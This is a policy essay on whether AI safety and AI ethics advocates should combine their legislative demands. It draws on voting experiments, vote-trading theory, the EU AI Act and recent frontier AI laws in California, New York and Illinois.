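In an endorsement trade, the ethics group may be tempted to stop helping if the governor signs the hiring bill in June while the frontier bill is still in committee, and no court will enforce the bargain. A combined bill avoids this problem because the governor signs both halves into law at once.

An experiment at the University of Konstanz shows how strong the temptation is. In *Reciprocity and Resistance to Comprehensive Reform*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) put 219 people into committees of three to vote on three bills. Each bill gave a different member six points and took two points from each of the others, so everyone gained two points if all three passed. In some sessions, the committee first voted on a package of all three bills, which any member could veto. After a veto, the members decided each bill separately by majority vote. A bill could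 then pass only if someone voted against their own interest, usually hoping that another member would return the favor.

When members could see each other's votes, 66 per cent of those who had the chance supported someone else's bill before their own came up. But only 25 per cent of members whose own bill had passed supported a later one. In sessions without a package, the figure was 30 per cent. Secret ballots made members less trusting and slightly less likely to return support.

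The members whose bill came first benefited from this, and they noticed. With open ballots they vetoed the package 47 per cent of the time, against about 16 per cent for the others, and their veto rate rose from roughly 20 per cent in the early rounds to 70 per cent in the late ones. On average, a veto earned them 1.5 points more than the package would have. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, by Fischbacher and Schudy, reports a later experiment in which trading still favoured early proposals when a chair chose the order. A package therefore protects the camp whose bill would come second, but the camp that expects to go first has a reason to refuse it.

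Real campaigners will probably keep their promises more often than these students did. The experimenters reshuffled the committees every round and let nobody talk, so nobody could build a reputation. Casella and Macé describe a model in which legislators who meet repeatedly keep their bargains if they care enough about future votes. This offers some reassurance to two groups that expect to lobby in Sacramento for twenty years, but less to a safety group that thinks the next two sessions matter more than all the later ones, because that group can't easily wait to punish an ally who lets it down.

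### What the safety side has to get

Mowshowitz accepts bargains of this kind on one condition. He writes in thezvi that other groups may want stronger rules on deepfakes, voice clones or copyright than he thinks ideal, and that politics requires room for compromise, "If you also get what you need." This condition rules out a bill whose only safety provision is a study commission, but it leaves open how much a group should concede and whether it would do better with a bill of its own.

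A rough calculation can help with both. It needs five guesses:

- S is the value of the safety provisions, as the safety group sees it.
- H is the harm the group sees in the rest of the bill.
- p is the chance that the combined bill becomes law.
- r is the chance that a safety-only bill would become law.
- q is the chance that an ethics-only bill would become law.

The group should combine the demands if p(S − H) > rS − qH. The left side is the expected value of the package to the group. The right side is the expected value if each camp pursues its own bill, counting the harm from an ethics bill that passes without the group's support.

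Suppose, with invented values, that S is 10, H is 4, and the chance of passing is 45 per cent for the combined bill and 30 per cent for the safety-only bill. The combined bill is then worth 0.45 × (10 − 4), or 2.7. If the ethics bill has no chance by itself, separate bills are worth 0.3 × 10, or 3.0, and the group should decline to combine them. If the ethics bill has a 40 per cent chance, separate bills are worth 3.0 − (0.4 × 4), or 1.4, and the group should combine them. The two options are equal when q, the ethics bill's chance of passing by itself, is 7.5 per cent.

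A bill the group dislikes becomes a better partner as its own chance of passing rises. Rearranging the inequality as (p − r)S > (p − q)H shows why. Combining the bills raises the chance that the safety provisions become law from r to p, and the chance that the harmful provisions do from q to p. The package adds little harm if the ethics bill would probably have passed anyway, but it adds more if that bill had no chance alone, because the safety group has then given the harmful provisions a way to become law.

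If the ethics camp is indifferent to the safety provisions, it gains from the package only when p is greater than q, because otherwise its own bill is at least as likely to pass alone. In the example, both camps should therefore want a combined bill when the ethics bill's chance of passing alone is between 7.5 and 45 per cent. Above 45 per cent, combining the bills would make the ethics provisions less likely to pass and give the ethics camp nothing in return, so the safety group could expect a refusal.

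The inequality alone can also favour a package that fails Mowshowitz's condition. Suppose the safety half is cut until S is 3, H is still 4, and a safety-only bill this weak would have a 20 per cent chance of passing. With p at 0.45 and q at 0.4, the package is worth −0.45 and separate bills are worth −1.0, so the inequality favours combining them. Yet the group would be campaigning for a law that it believes does more harm than good, because a bill it likes even less might pass otherwise. Some lobbyists would call that damage control, but the group could also oppose the ethics bill or ask for amendments, and the formula leaves out both options. A group that takes Mowshowitz's condition seriously should insist that S exceed H before it considers the odds.

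### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that a failed package leaves nothing behind. That is realistic when a governor vetoes a bill after the legislature has adjourned, but too pessimistic when a bill stalls in the spring and its author can still save part of it. Suppose the ethics bill has no chance alone, but the safety provisions get a second try with a 10 per cent chance after the package fails. That adds 0.55 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.55, and raises the package from 2.7 to 3.25, above the 3.0 for separate bills. Looking further ahead has the same effect, since a later bill may pass, as when Newsom signed a frontier bill a year after vetoing SB 1047. The drawback, as the Konstanz students found, is that the partner with the stronger half has less reason to stay in the package if either half can survive alone.

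The calculation also assumes that a combined bill passes with both halves intact. Suppose legislators remove the safety provisions in 40 per cent of the cases where the bill passes. The package is then worth 0.45 × (6 − 4), or 0.9, which is less than the 1.4 from separate bills even with a strong ethics bill.

| Change to the example | Chance of an ethics-only bill | Combined bill | Separate bills |
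|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| None | 0.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Safety half gets a second try with a 0.1 chance | 0 | 3.25 | 3.0 |
| 40 per cent risk of losing the safety half | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Combined bill's chance falls to 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The value of the provisions can also change. A single body that licenses auditors for both camps might work better than two underfunded ones, which would raise S, but it might spend its whole budget on audits of hiring software. The chances of passage depend on what the groups do. If a safety group refuses a package, the ethics camp may not support the frontier bill, which would push r below 30 per cent.

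H is the hardest of the five numbers to guess, for the same reasons that Colorado's law was hard to judge. A group that doesn't know whether the ethics provisions do any harm should do the calculation twice, once with H at zero and once with H high. If H is zero, the group should combine the demands whenever p is greater than r. If a high H reverses the answer, the group needs to study the provisions before it bargains over them.

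The same arithmetic can be applied to an endorsement trade. Suppose each camp's help would raise the other bill's chance by ten percentage points, but the ethics camp reciprocates only one time in four, as in Konstanz. The safety group gains 0.25 on average from the help it receives and loses 0.4 from the help it gives. To benefit overall, it would need to expect reciprocation more than 40 per cent of the time. If it sees no harm in the ethics bill, the trade takes only staff time and may be worthwhile even with an unreliable ally.

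### More provisions, more opponents

The hardest number for a lobbyist to defend is p, because adding provisions brings in both supporters and opponents. Adding AB 1018 to SB 1047 would have brought in AB 1018's supporters, but also a longer list of opponents. Mowshowitz thinks Newsom would have been more likely to veto a more comprehensive bill, even though Newsom wrote that he wanted one. If Mowshowitz is right, p was below r, and a package would have lowered the safety side's chance of getting its own provisions.

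Legislators can also reject a package even though they would have passed each part. Casella and Macé credit the statistician Joseph Kadane with this observation. Imagine three legislators and three bills. Each bill gives two legislators a gain of 1 and the third a loss of 3, and a different legislator loses each time. Every bill passes alone by two votes to one. Combined, the bills give each legislator 1 + 1 − 3, or −1, so all three vote no. California's record looks more like this than like a case of two bills too weak to pass separately, since SB 1047 and SB 7 each passed both chambers comfortably. A package makes more sense where one camp's bill keeps failing to reach the floor.

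Too many partners can also make a package bad for everyone in it. Casella and Macé work through an example from Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia in which each of three voters gains 3 from their own proposal and loses 2 from each of the others. Two voters who package their proposals each end up 1 better off and can outvote the third, but a package of all three leaves everyone 1 worse off. Wiblin's omnibus would have had at least four or five partners. A safety group that can accept the hiring rules may find that rules on voice clones, online speech and copyright, each tolerable separately, together do more harm than the frontier provisions do good.

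A chain of small deals can end just as badly. *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) shows that a series of trades can leave everybody worse off even when each trade benefits both traders. In its example, three legislators face six bills, all of which would pass. Any two of them can gain by agreeing to defeat two bills. Each gives up a bill worth 2 to them and gets rid of one worth −4. The third legislator, who liked both bills, loses out.

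| | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades, all six bills pass | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Legislators 2 and 3 trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Legislators 1 and 2 then trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Legislators 1 and 3 then trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the end, all six bills have failed and everyone has 0 instead of 2. Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trades were probably good for society but that systematic trading was dangerous. For AI bills, the danger is a chain of deals that produces a bill no one in the chain has agreed to. A safety group could settle with the unions, the unions could settle with the hospitals by exempting them, and the hospitals' allies in the legislature could then want a concession in the frontier title.

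Casella and Macé report that such bargaining must end if only pairs can trade and each trade has to change an outcome, because each person keeps giving up votes on what matters less to them for votes on what matters more. It may end badly, as it does in the table. They also report that if groups of any size can trade, some sequence of deals always leads to a stable result, meaning one that no group of traders can improve on for all its members. That result can't leave everyone worse off than another available outcome would, because the whole committee could have agreed to change it. Other sequences may repeat without end. These findings assume that people hand over votes as if they were physical objects, which endorsements are not. The findings are still a reason for the organisations in a coalition to negotiate the text all together rather than in pairs.

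### Amendments meant to kill the bill

Opponents can defeat a bill by amending it. Political scientists call an addition a killer amendment if a majority would have passed the original bill, but majorities vote to add the amendment and then to reject the amended bill. This only works if the amendment raises a second issue that divides the bill's supporters.

The standard example is a 1956 bill in the US House of Representatives to help states build schools. Time magazine put its cost at $1.6 billion, for 300,000 classrooms over four years. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black Democrat from Manhattan, proposed an amendment to deny the money to states that defied the Supreme Court's rulings against segregated schools. The House adopted his amendment 225 to 192, according to Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*, and then defeated the bill. In the account that the political scientist William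 Riker made famous, northern Democrats wanted the schools with Powell's condition, while southern Democrats wanted them without it. Many Republicans, who opposed federal aid, voted for the amendment and then against the bill, which the amendment had made unacceptable to the South.

Northern Democrats could have saved the bill by voting against Powell's amendment. But they would have had to explain to Black constituents why they had voted to fund segregated schools, and few would have accepted parliamentary tactics as a reason. Powell wanted to keep federal money from paying for segregation, not to kill the bill, and his supporters could fairly say that a school bill without that condition was not worth having.

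Scholars have argued for decades about whether the amendment killed the bill, because nobody can be sure how southern Democrats would have voted without it. Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, cite party leaders' private counts, which suggest that enough southerners would have voted yes. They also looked for similar cases in House votes from 1953 to 2004. Of 134 measures that failed on final passage, 26 had earlier been amended by recorded vote, and only five of those, including the school bill, appear to have failed because of the amendment. A safety group is therefore unlikely to face a killer amendment often. But the study could not count bills that their sponsors weakened or withdrew because they feared one.

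Another of the five is closer to a deal between AI camps. In 1974 the House considered a bill to continue federal support for sugar growers. Members friendly to organised labour added protections for workers, although the Agriculture Committee's chairman warned them not to turn a sugar programme into a welfare programme. Some Republicans who might have voted for the sugar programme alone then refused to support the bill, and it failed. As with Powell, the people who proposed the additions probably wanted them.

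An opponent of a frontier bill could try the same thing by proposing an amendment that lets anyone harmed by a biased algorithm sue for large damages. Legislators who care about discrimination would find that hard to vote against, and moderates would then desert the amended bill. Civil rights groups are best placed to stop this. If they tell their friends in the legislature that the amendment is meant to defeat the bill, a member can vote against it without seeming to side with biased employers. They have a reason to do so if the bill already contains something they want, but a safety group that refused to include their demands has little right to ask for their help.

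### Losing half of the package

Legislators can also cut part of a bill and pass the rest, as they did when they took automated decision systems out of AB 2013. They could cut the frontier provisions from a combined bill in the same way. A legislator who has worked on a bill for two years would usually rather pass part of it than nothing, and in the last week of the session a governor's staff may offer a signature in exchange for the cut.

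A clause that cancels the whole law if any part is removed gives little protection, since legislators who can delete a chapter can delete the clause too. The two camps would do better to agree, before the bill is introduced, on which provisions each cannot give up. Each could then promise in writing to withdraw its support if the bill's author removes the other's provisions. The ethics group could still break that promise, as it could in an endorsement trade, but it would have to do so publicly, in front of the author and the safety group. Having two legislators write the bill, one allied with each camp, would make a quiet deal even harder.

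Courts can split a package as well. More than forty state constitutions limit a bill to one subject, partly to stop legislators from assembling majorities for unrelated proposals that would fail alone. California's constitution requires a statute to "embrace but one subject", which its title must express. The state's courts require only that the provisions be reasonably related to each other and to a common purpose. But in *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987), the California Supreme Court held that "fiscal affairs" was too broad a subject to cover a bill that changed about 150 sections of state law.

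A California bill that regulated both hiring software and frontier models would probably count as having one subject if its title and findings explained the connection, for instance by describing both sets of rules as duties to test AI systems and report their failures. Wiblin's omnibus would be more likely to fail the single-subject test. Copyright in actors' performances, campaign disinformation and laboratory safeguards against pathogens all involve AI, but a judge might decide that "artificial intelligence", like "fiscal affairs", is too broad to count as one subject.

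If a bill's title omits one of its subjects, California's constitution voids only the part of the law on that subject. For a coalition, that could be worse than losing the whole law, because one camp would keep its half. In 2025, a Minnesota trial judge made a similar ruling, striking down a ban on a type of gun trigger but leaving the rest of an omnibus law of more than 1,400 pages in place. Congress has no single-subject rule, and New York's applies only to private and local bills, so a package faces less legal risk there than in California, Texas or Colorado.

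### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has come closer than any American government to enacting a large combined bill. In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act, which at that point regulated AI almost entirely by how it was used. The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and required testing, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" uses in areas including hiring, credit, education and policing. It had no separate duties for a model without a set purpose, so a company could sell such a model to thousands of businesses and leave each of them to comply with the law.

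People from both camps objected. The Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from AI, lobbied to bring general-purpose systems into the Act. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, published a brief making the same demand. More than fifty experts supported it, including Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI and her criticism of talk about existential risk. They worried that developers would pass the blame for flawed models to customers who couldn't inspect them.

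In December 2022 the Council, which represents EU member governments, proposed applying some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and letting the Commission settle the details later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models famous, and added duties for their developers to its version of the bill. That autumn France, Germany and Italy resisted, asking for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for models. The developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, lobbied for lighter rules. Talks stalled in November, and for a few weeks the dispute over models threatened the rules on hiring and policing too.

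Negotiators settled the rules for models first, then argued at length about police use of facial recognition before reaching a deal in December 2023. Parliament gave up its demand for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Even the chapter on models therefore includes demands from both camps.

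Safety and ethics advocates did not negotiate this as a deal, but the inequality explains why safety advocates were right to join. A separate European law on frontier models had almost no chance (r was close to zero), because only the Commission can propose EU legislation and it had not planned one. The use-based rules were likely to pass anyway (q was high), so a safety advocate who thought the high-risk duties wasteful added little harm by attaching model rules to them. The ethics camp risked more, because the dispute over models could have blocked a bill that was otherwise close to agreement, but it had less reason to object because many of its members also wanted the model rules.

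American safety groups, by contrast, can find their own sponsor in a state legislature, which makes r much higher. General bills on algorithmic discrimination have also struggled, which makes q lower. Both weaken the case for combining the two camps' demands.

The Act's history since it passed is less encouraging for packages. It took effect in stages, and in July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies called for a two-year pause on the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They got a delay only for the high-risk systems. The Commission proposed it that November in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

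| Part of the AI Act | Original start | After the 2026 Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission can fine developers of these models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

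On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An applicant rejected by hiring software had to wait another sixteen months for the Act's main protections. The ethics camp still had its bans, which were already in force, and the Omnibus added new ones, from December 2026, on AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent or sexual images of children. But the delayed duties had been the centre of the original proposal.

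The two halves probably fared differently for practical reasons. The model rules bind a small number of developers, who already had a code of practice, published in July 2025. The high-risk rules affect thousands of companies across the economy, which were waiting for unfinished standards and could complain to their national governments. An American combined bill would have the same imbalance. Its drafters could reduce the danger by giving both halves the same start date and by writing the testing methods for hiring software into the bill, so that companies needn't wait for a standards body, but a later legislature could still change the dates.

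By the summer of 2026, the safety provisions of Europe's law were in force, and safety advocates no longer needed the ethics camp's help to keep them. They were in the same position as the ethics group whose hiring bill passes in June, with the camps reversed. Putting both camps' demands in one law had removed the temptation to walk away before the vote, but a safety group that wanted ethics advocates to trust its next offer would still have had to lobby against delaying the ethics provisions.

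## What narrow frontier bills won and gave up

European safety advocates got their rules as part of a much larger law. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, American advocates got theirs mostly through bills that dealt almost entirely with frontier models.

Dean Ball had recommended something like this the day after the veto. In *What Comes After SB 1047?* he asked whether frontier models should be audited, whether AI lab employees should have whistleblower protection, and whether the labs should have to disclose more. He bet that if safety advocates and other technology optimists put real effort into any one of these questions, "something sensible would emerge".

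Scott Alexander thought the sponsors of SB 1047 had already weakened the bill and won nobody over. In Astral Codex Ten, he asked whether some hidden group of opponents would support it if the sponsors weakened it a little more, and he thought it was up to Ball to show that such a group existed. He also noted that Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 per cent on average after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq, even though prediction markets had given the bill a one-in-three chance of becoming law. If investors expected the bill to cost these companies next to nothing, a cheaper bill would have saved them little.

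By September 2026, state legislatures had passed some version of each of Ball's three pieces. These bills required much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, but several of SB 1047's opponents still complained.

### California's SB 53

The working group that Newsom appointed after the veto reported in June 2025. Its recommendations mostly matched the policies he had rejected, except that they included little on legal liability, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Scott Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the report and tailored it to win Newsom's support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

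The law's main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, responds to them and protects its model weights. With every new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It must also send that office confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. This last duty matters to people who worry about losing control of a model, because the danger may begin long before the model is released.

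SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's strictest provisions. It doesn't require developers to take reasonable care to prevent a disaster, and it doesn't forbid them to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also doesn't require a way to shut a model down or checks on customers who rent large computing clusters, and it doesn't create a Board of Frontier Models. Each company decides for itself what counts as adequate protection, so a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it has complied.

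Wiener gave up more on 5 September, a few weeks before the signature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes, which include these:

| | Before September 2025 | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
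| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Certain employees only |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | The Attorney General | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| Stolen weights or loss of control | Reportable without injury | Reportable only after death or injury |

For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The change to incident reporting may matter more. If thieves copied a model that could help design a pathogen, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft until somebody was hurt.

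These cuts made the bill lighter, but they also removed two provisions that both camps wanted, each for its own reasons: independent auditors and protection for contractors.

The bill kept SB 1047's public computing cluster, CalCompute. A consortium of 14 people will design it if the legislature funds the work. Three members will represent labour organisations, and three will come from groups such as ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest campaigners. These seats are the law's clearest concession to the ethics camp. They give the camp some influence over the cluster, but none over how companies use AI to hire or monitor workers.

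### Who came round

Anthropic had cautiously supported SB 1047, and it endorsed SB 53. In its letter, it contrasted SB 53's disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, didn't endorse SB 53. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law partly meets that request by letting the state's emergency office accept federal rules on incidents that are at least as strict as California's.

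The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet moved from opposing the bill to opposing it "unless amended". They thanked Wiener for his changes but called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to fix a violation. They also objected that the bill exempted small developers of powerful models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Other trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress, stayed opposed. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode, told Transformer. That summer, Meta and a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman each launched a political fund to fight AI regulation.

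So Alexander was largely right about the industry's lobbyists, who accepted each concession and kept objecting. But SB 1047 had already passed the legislature without their support. Newsom vetoed it, then signed the lighter SB 53. The lighter bill also won Ball over, at least mildly. He doubted that it would ease the public's worries about AI but said that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

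The bill's other supporters are more surprising, because it did nothing about discrimination or surveillance. Its sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The other organisations listed in support include the California Federation of Labor Unions, an ironworkers' council, SEIU California, TechEquity Action, Oakland Privacy and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, where Ayrapetyan had complained about the attention SB 1047 received.

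They included SEIU and TechEquity, which had campaigned for AB 1018 without any registered support from SB 53's safety sponsors. A safety group could conclude that it needn't put ethics demands in its bills, since ethics advocates will support the bills anyway. It could also conclude that it now owes these organisations support in return.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and its first version was closer to SB 1047. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, describes two main duties for developers that spend at least $100 million on training. They would have had to publish a safety protocol and put in place "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. Penalties ran from $10 million to $30 million.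 Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, and the bill protected both employees and contractors who reported dangers.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in late 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April 2026. By then it had moved much closer to SB 53. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires audits. This similarity suggests that New York's separate duty to prevent unreasonable risks was changed or dropped.

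Illinois built on SB 53 and restored some of what Wiener had removed. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It uses California's $500 million revenue threshold and also requires companies to publish a framework and follow it. But it gives them only 72 hours to report most incidents, allows fines of up to $3 million for a repeat violation, and requires them to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. New York initially passed a similar audit provision, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent audit requirement in current New York or California law.

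The auditor must report any material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The Attorney General and the state's emergency agency can read the whole report, while the public gets a summary. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out its main weakness in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). A company could keep every promise it made, and the auditor would confirm it, but the model could still be dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal rule closer to what Wisor wants, under which an outside evaluator would judge the risks itself and publish its disagreements with the company.

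OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. The Illinois House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. TechNet objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The law does not cover hiring or surveillance. Ethics advocates won no provisions in it, though its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, named medical care and education as subjects for later work.

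### California's auditing laws

TechNet and its allies had used the same objection in California, and it worked against both camps. Legislators removed audits from SB 53, a bill on biased health-care software and two bills on companion chatbots. The business groups said this was because AI auditing barely existed as a profession and had no agreed standards or discipline for bad auditors. In *SB 813* (2026), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the lack of a framework for AI auditing seemed to be the main obstacle to mandatory audits.

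Two bills were meant to support independent auditing of AI. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 sets out how "independent verification organizations" can qualify to assess AI systems. Fathom, an AI policy non-profit, sponsored SB 813, and various safety groups supported it. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, and Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, were better known for their ethics and labour bills.

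As of June 2026, SB 813 would have set up a seven-member commission to write standards, with one seat for a representative of workers' interests and another for civil society. Encode wanted the legislature to appoint some of the members, and McNerney agreed to let it appoint two. The Chamber of Commerce replied that seven people couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI.

Newsom signed both bills on 9 September, after the Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes a voluntary scheme under the Government Operations Agency, in which working groups collect outside opinions. It doesn't mention a commission, so the commission seems to have been dropped, along with its seat for workers, which was labour's clearest gain in SB 813.

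| Law | Who has the main duties | Independent audits | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | No | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Broadly the same developers | No, according to Latham & Watkins | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Every year | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
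| California SB 813 | Organisations that want to verify AI systems | Voluntary | January 2027 |

Of these laws, SB 813 still comes closest to serving both camps. It covers AI systems as well as models, so a verifier could in principle specialise in hiring software or in pathogens. Using a verifier is voluntary, but if either camp now writes a bill that requires audits, business groups will find it harder to say that no one could carry them out.

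### How much narrowness explains

A bill can be narrow because it covers few subjects or because it imposes light duties. SB 1047 already covered few subjects. SB 53 differed from it mainly by imposing lighter duties on developers, so its success is stronger evidence that light duties help a bill become law than that leaving out ethics demands does.

Newsom's signing of SB 53 also casts doubt on the view that he vetoed SB 1047 because it was too narrow. Like SB 1047, SB 53 does not cover small models or how people use a system, and its main duties exempt even frontier developers if their revenue is low enough. Newsom evidently did not require rules on hiring and insurance before he would sign a bill, which weakens the argument that a coalition of safety and ethics advocates would have done better with him.

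Other things changed between 2024 and 2026, and each might explain some of the success:

- Newsom had commissioned the report behind SB 53, which made the bill harder for him to reject.
- Most frontier companies other than Meta had signed the EU's code of practice by September 2025, so they had already agreed to write safety frameworks. California mainly added the duty to publish them.
- Didech told the audience at the Illinois signing that an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility had already happened. He also alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous a cyberweapon for public release.
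- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that the government should be able to block a frontier model's release if it failed safety tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. In 2024 his company had wanted to work out the tests gradually before anyone made them compulsory.

OpenAI's position is particularly hard to explain by how light the bills are. It asked for a way around California's requirements in 2025, then supported a stricter law in Illinois in 2026. If it had only wanted weaker duties, it should have preferred California's SB 53. An OpenAI official told Illinois senators that the company would rather have federal rules, but that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". For a company that operates everywhere, three similar laws may be better than one mild law and two unpredictable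 ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes the three laws as, in effect, a national standard.

Narrow, light frontier bills could pass in the political conditions of 2025 and 2026. But nobody in these states brought a combined bill to a vote, so it is unknown whether a bill that also regulated hiring software would have failed.

### The complaint about present harms

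In August 2024, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She said it largely ignored discrimination, misinformation, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs, which were already hurting people (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Eight days later, she and other California Democrats in Congress made much the same complaint in a second letter (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024).

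In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024), the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig answered that rejecting the bill for leaving out other harms was like rejecting a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods. He agreed that California should deal with those other harms, and noted that legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many of them on those subjects. He also objected to the word "hypothetical". Nobody claimed that an AI model had already caused mass casualties, he wrote, because the purpose of the bill was to prevent them.

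Lessig's comparison answers the objection that a bill is bad because of what it leaves out. It doesn't answer the worry that legislators will spend the whole summer on wildfires and never get to floods, which was closer to Ayrapetyan's complaint. The evidence for that worry is mixed. In the autumn of 2025 Newsom signed SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots, but vetoed SB 7, on automated management, and a stricter chatbot bill for children. Signing SB 53 may have made the vetoes easier by letting him look tough on AI. But he had also vetoed SB 1047 when he had nothing comparable to point to, and his stated reasons for rejecting SB 7 had nothing to do with frontier models.

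Lofgren's second objection, which gets less attention, was that SB 1047 would have held developers to tests and standards that scientists hadn't yet developed. She supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and wanted the legislature to set the rest aside for further study. SB 53 kept the two parts she liked and let companies describe their own tests instead of meeting a standard. It addressed much of her letter without any clause on discrimination or deepfakes. A safety group that hears the complaint about present harms should therefore ask what else the critic dislikes, because other objections may be easier to address.

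### False comfort

Some of SB 1047's early admirers thought it had become too weak to be useful. Among them were Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, who founded the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for disclosure of training data. In *California SB 1047* (2024), they wrote that lobbyists had turned a watchdog into a lapdog. State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, had removed the new regulator and limited the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm occurred. Eleveld and Jaisimha hoped the bill would be a foundation for more, but feared that legislators would ignore later proposals because they believed SB 1047 "took care of all that".

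That fear applies even more to SB 53, which their coalition supported although it is weaker than the bill they criticised. The legislature stayed interested, passing SB 813 and AB 1405 the following year, and Illinois used California's law as a base for something stricter. This suggests that a weak first law can help bring about a stronger one, but the evidence covers only two years and a handful of states, and the alarming incidents of 2026 would have kept legislators interested anyway.

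The public could be misled even if legislators aren't. A reader who finds a long safety framework on a company's website may assume the government has approved it, when no one has judged whether it is adequate. In California, no outside auditor checks whether the company follows it. Transformer therefore concluded that catching a violation would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up, but the law protects only some of them.

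The published frameworks have one use that doesn't depend on the state. If a model injures people, their lawyers can compare the developer's framework with its competitors' and argue that it fell short of what the industry considers reasonable care. That might recover a little of the liability Wiener gave up, but only after the injury and only if a court agrees. A safety group that campaigns for a disclosure law could reduce the false comfort by calling it a disclosure law. But the group has a reason not to, since calling it a "landmark safety law" raises more money and flatters the governor who signed it.

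### Waiting for a better bill

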